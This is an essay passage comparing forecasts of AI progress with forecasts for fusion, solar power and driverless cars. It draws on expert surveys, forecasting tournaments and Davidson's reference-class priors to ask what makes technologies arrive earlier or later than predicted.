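In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They had four months to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

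One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three written tests for language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. The four errors were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores.

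The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while specialists had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The tournament's forecasts were too late for software and too early for industrial equipment, so a general tendency towards optimism can't explain both errors.

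AI researchers have also underestimated their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, for AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported. Mathematicians dispute the credit for the method, but AI took about 3 years instead of 27, an overrun ratio of 0.11. Doubling the researchers' estimate because of fusion's record would have moved the expected date to 2077.

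Armstrong and Sotala used another of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate why nobody can predict discoveries that depend on insight. Someone proved it with AI in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala were right that the dates of such discoveries are uncertain, but that means the discoveries could also come early.

AI has also progressed quickly on paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are evidence of fast progress but not of a forecasting error, because there is no earlier prediction to compare them with.

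Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that September that it had met the goal, which gives an overrun ratio of about 1. But the forecast covered only eleven months, and "intern" is a loose milestone. In October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a human researcher two to four hours. The company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, can't be scored yet.

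### How surveyed dates have moved

Surveys usually ask experts for the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose results first appeared in 2014, found a median between 2040 and 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, and Grace and colleagues repeated its questions in 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019. The latest figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

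| Survey | Date with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |

From 2016 to 2023 the date moved 14 years earlier, a slip rate of −2. Almost all of that change came in the last year, after the release of ChatGPT. The date has barely moved since Müller and Bostrom's survey. The surveys used different samples and definitions, so neither calculation deserves much weight. Some of the people surveyed in 2016 answered again in 2019, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

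Forecasts depend as much on the wording of the question as on the year of the survey. In 2023, researchers were asked about human-level AI, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents estimated the chance of it arriving by given years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The other half estimated the years by which the chance would reach given levels, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. For machines that could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, researchers' forecast was 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them.

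Sarma and colleagues find the shift in AI forecasts towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the people behind all three saw the same new AI products, so their errors may be related. Fusion forecasts have also moved earlier since the early 2000s, and no plant has yet confirmed them.

Near-term forecasts are easier to check. In the 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts still gave 2050 for AGI, though their definition required it to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

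### Davidson's four reference classes

The comparison with fusion relies on a single reference class. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used four reference classes to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, deliberately ignoring everything about how AI works.

The method is a modified version of Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of trying, which is absurd for a hard technology. Davidson replaces it with a chance of 1 in k. With Davidson's preferred setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

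m / (k + n + m − 1)

Davidson counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without success (n = 64), and the forecast covers the next 16 years (m = 16). The probability of success in that period is 16 / 81, or 20 per cent, with Laplace's k of 2, and falls to 16 / 379, or 4 per cent, if k is 300.

Davidson chose k by asking what past technologies suggest. The last column applies the formula to each figure.

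| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | 4% or 12% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

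The first class also gives a lower limit of 1 in 3,000, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 0.5 per cent. Estimates from that class alone can therefore differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting increases in computing power instead of calendar years raises the central estimate from 4 to 15 per cent. Davidson's overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18.

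Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, agrees that the choice of classes makes a very big difference. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the guide called the framework "useless", arguing that no real event corresponds to a "first trial" with a definite chance of success.

The 11 ambitious technologies in Davidson's first class had a median completion time of 75 years, but Davidson acknowledges that all of them succeeded. Fusion research has now lasted 75 years without producing a commercial plant, so adding it would lower the estimate. The figure for conjectures describes how quickly people solved them, and AI has since begun solving some of the hardest.

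A deeper limitation is that the calendar-year version of the formula gives almost the same estimate for AGI and fusion. At the end of 2026, with k at 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / 379 and the chance of a fusion plant is 10 / 384, both about 2.6 per cent. The AGI estimate has also fallen since 2021, even though AI progressed rapidly over those five years. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for what people know about the technology. Choosing the reference class and making the adjustment both require evidence about what causes delay.

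### Solar panels and driverless cars

Solar power shows that a physical technology can also arrive earlier than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected in its main scenario that world solar capacity would reach 244 gigawatts in 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016, after 7 years instead of 21, an overrun ratio of one third.

The agency's scenario assumed that governments would add no new policies, so it was a conditional forecast. But in later editions the agency still expected yearly installations to level off, and installations kept growing. The agency was also forecasting a product that was already on sale. Solar panels had taken decades to get from the laboratory to the market, and the rapid growth came only after that.

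Driverless cars were late, although they depend heavily on software. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction, which gives an overrun ratio of 1.6. Ford promised a driverless taxi service by 2021 and never launched one. According to a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk has said almost every year since 2015 that Tesla would achieve full autonomy within about a year, which is a slip rate of about 1 for a decade.

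Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. That month California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. A rider in one of Waymo's cities could reasonably say that driverless cars have arrived, but most of the world still has none.

Engineers can change a car's software in a day, but proving that the new version is safe takes much longer. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of it covering n million miles without one would be

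e^(−n/100)

A company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash for the company to be 95 per cent confident that they were no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven just over 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Less serious crashes happen more often, so it takes fewer miles to gather evidence about them. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

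### What separates early arrivals from late ones

Solar power is the only early arrival in the table below.

| | Fusion plants | Fast airliners | Driverless cars | Solar panels since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to test a new version | Years | Years | Days for software, years for safety | Months |
| One unit | Costs billions | Costs tens of millions or more | A car | A panel |
| Investment | Fell for decades, now rising | Ample for Concorde, scarce since | Ample | Growing fast |
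| Physical construction | Large and new each time | Complex assembly | Mostly ordinary cars | Simple and repeated |
| Regulation | Little effect so far | Ban on supersonic flight over land | Permission place by place | Light |
| Demand at the likely price | Few markets at first | Weak | Strong where available | Strong, at first with subsidies |

Four cases are too few to prove which feature matters most, but they show that some advantages aren't enough to keep a technology on schedule. Concorde was late despite having all the money it needed, and driverless cars were late despite being small units with eager customers. The clearest difference is how long builders need to find out whether a new version is good enough. This explains the delays in both fusion, where a tokamak takes a decade to build, and driverless cars, which take years to prove safe. It also fits the better record of computing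 forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list and in Japan's surveys.

### Applying the features to AI capability

Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do from how widely people use it. On capability, AI looks much more like solar panels than like fusion, because researchers can test a change to a model within hours and train a new flagship model within months. Feedback is especially fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. It is slower for work such as managing a company or developing a drug, so AI may improve less predictably there.

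The cost of a single training run is less encouraging. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on whether larger models keep getting more capable will come from runs costing $10 billion or more, several times what the National Ignition Facility cost to build. If investors refused to pay for the next big model, AI progress could stall, as fusion's triple product did after the 1990s.

AI developers have enough money for now. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on AI, whereas the whole private fusion industry has raised about $13 billion in its history. The technology companies are buying chips and data centres, which builders already know how to make. AI developers may still run short of good training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the stock of high-quality public writing between 2026 and 2032. Nobody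 knows how well machine-generated text can replace it.

Regulation has delayed AI capability very little so far, although a pause on training would change that. A forecast date for AGI is therefore partly conditional, as ERDA's 1998 date for a fusion reactor was, but few forecasters state the condition. Demand matters less directly because a laboratory can reach a technical milestone before anyone buys the result, though sales help pay for the next model.

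### Applying them to AI deployment

Deployment varies more by use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months because people could try it immediately for free and judge the answers themselves. A hospital or an airline can't test a new system so casually. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after that date. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a hospital that uses AI also has to decide who is liable for a missed tumour.

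Even easy access doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A study of Denmark's labour market found hardly any effect from AI up to early 2024. Today's agents are far better than the tools in either study, so these results are weak evidence about the present. They do show how a product can spread quickly before companies learn to use it well. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, partly because factories had to reorganise around it.

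Price could limit the most ambitious uses of AI. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A leading laboratory may find that worthwhile, but few other employers would pay it. This obstacle may not last, because AI prices can fall much faster than Concorde's fuel costs could.

Physical work also requires robots, factories and permits. Some researchers in the survey may have had these in mind when they predicted that every occupation would be automated 69 years after every task, although they were told to ignore adoption.

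Supporters of faster timelines reply that very capable AI could remove many of these obstacles itself, by adapting to each workplace and solving deployment problems. Past technologies couldn't do that, so their slow spread may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. The argument is strongest for office work, where an AI agent could reorganise files and train its users within days. It is weaker where regulators want a long safety record, because driverless cars would still have to drive 300 million miles to build one, however well they were designed.
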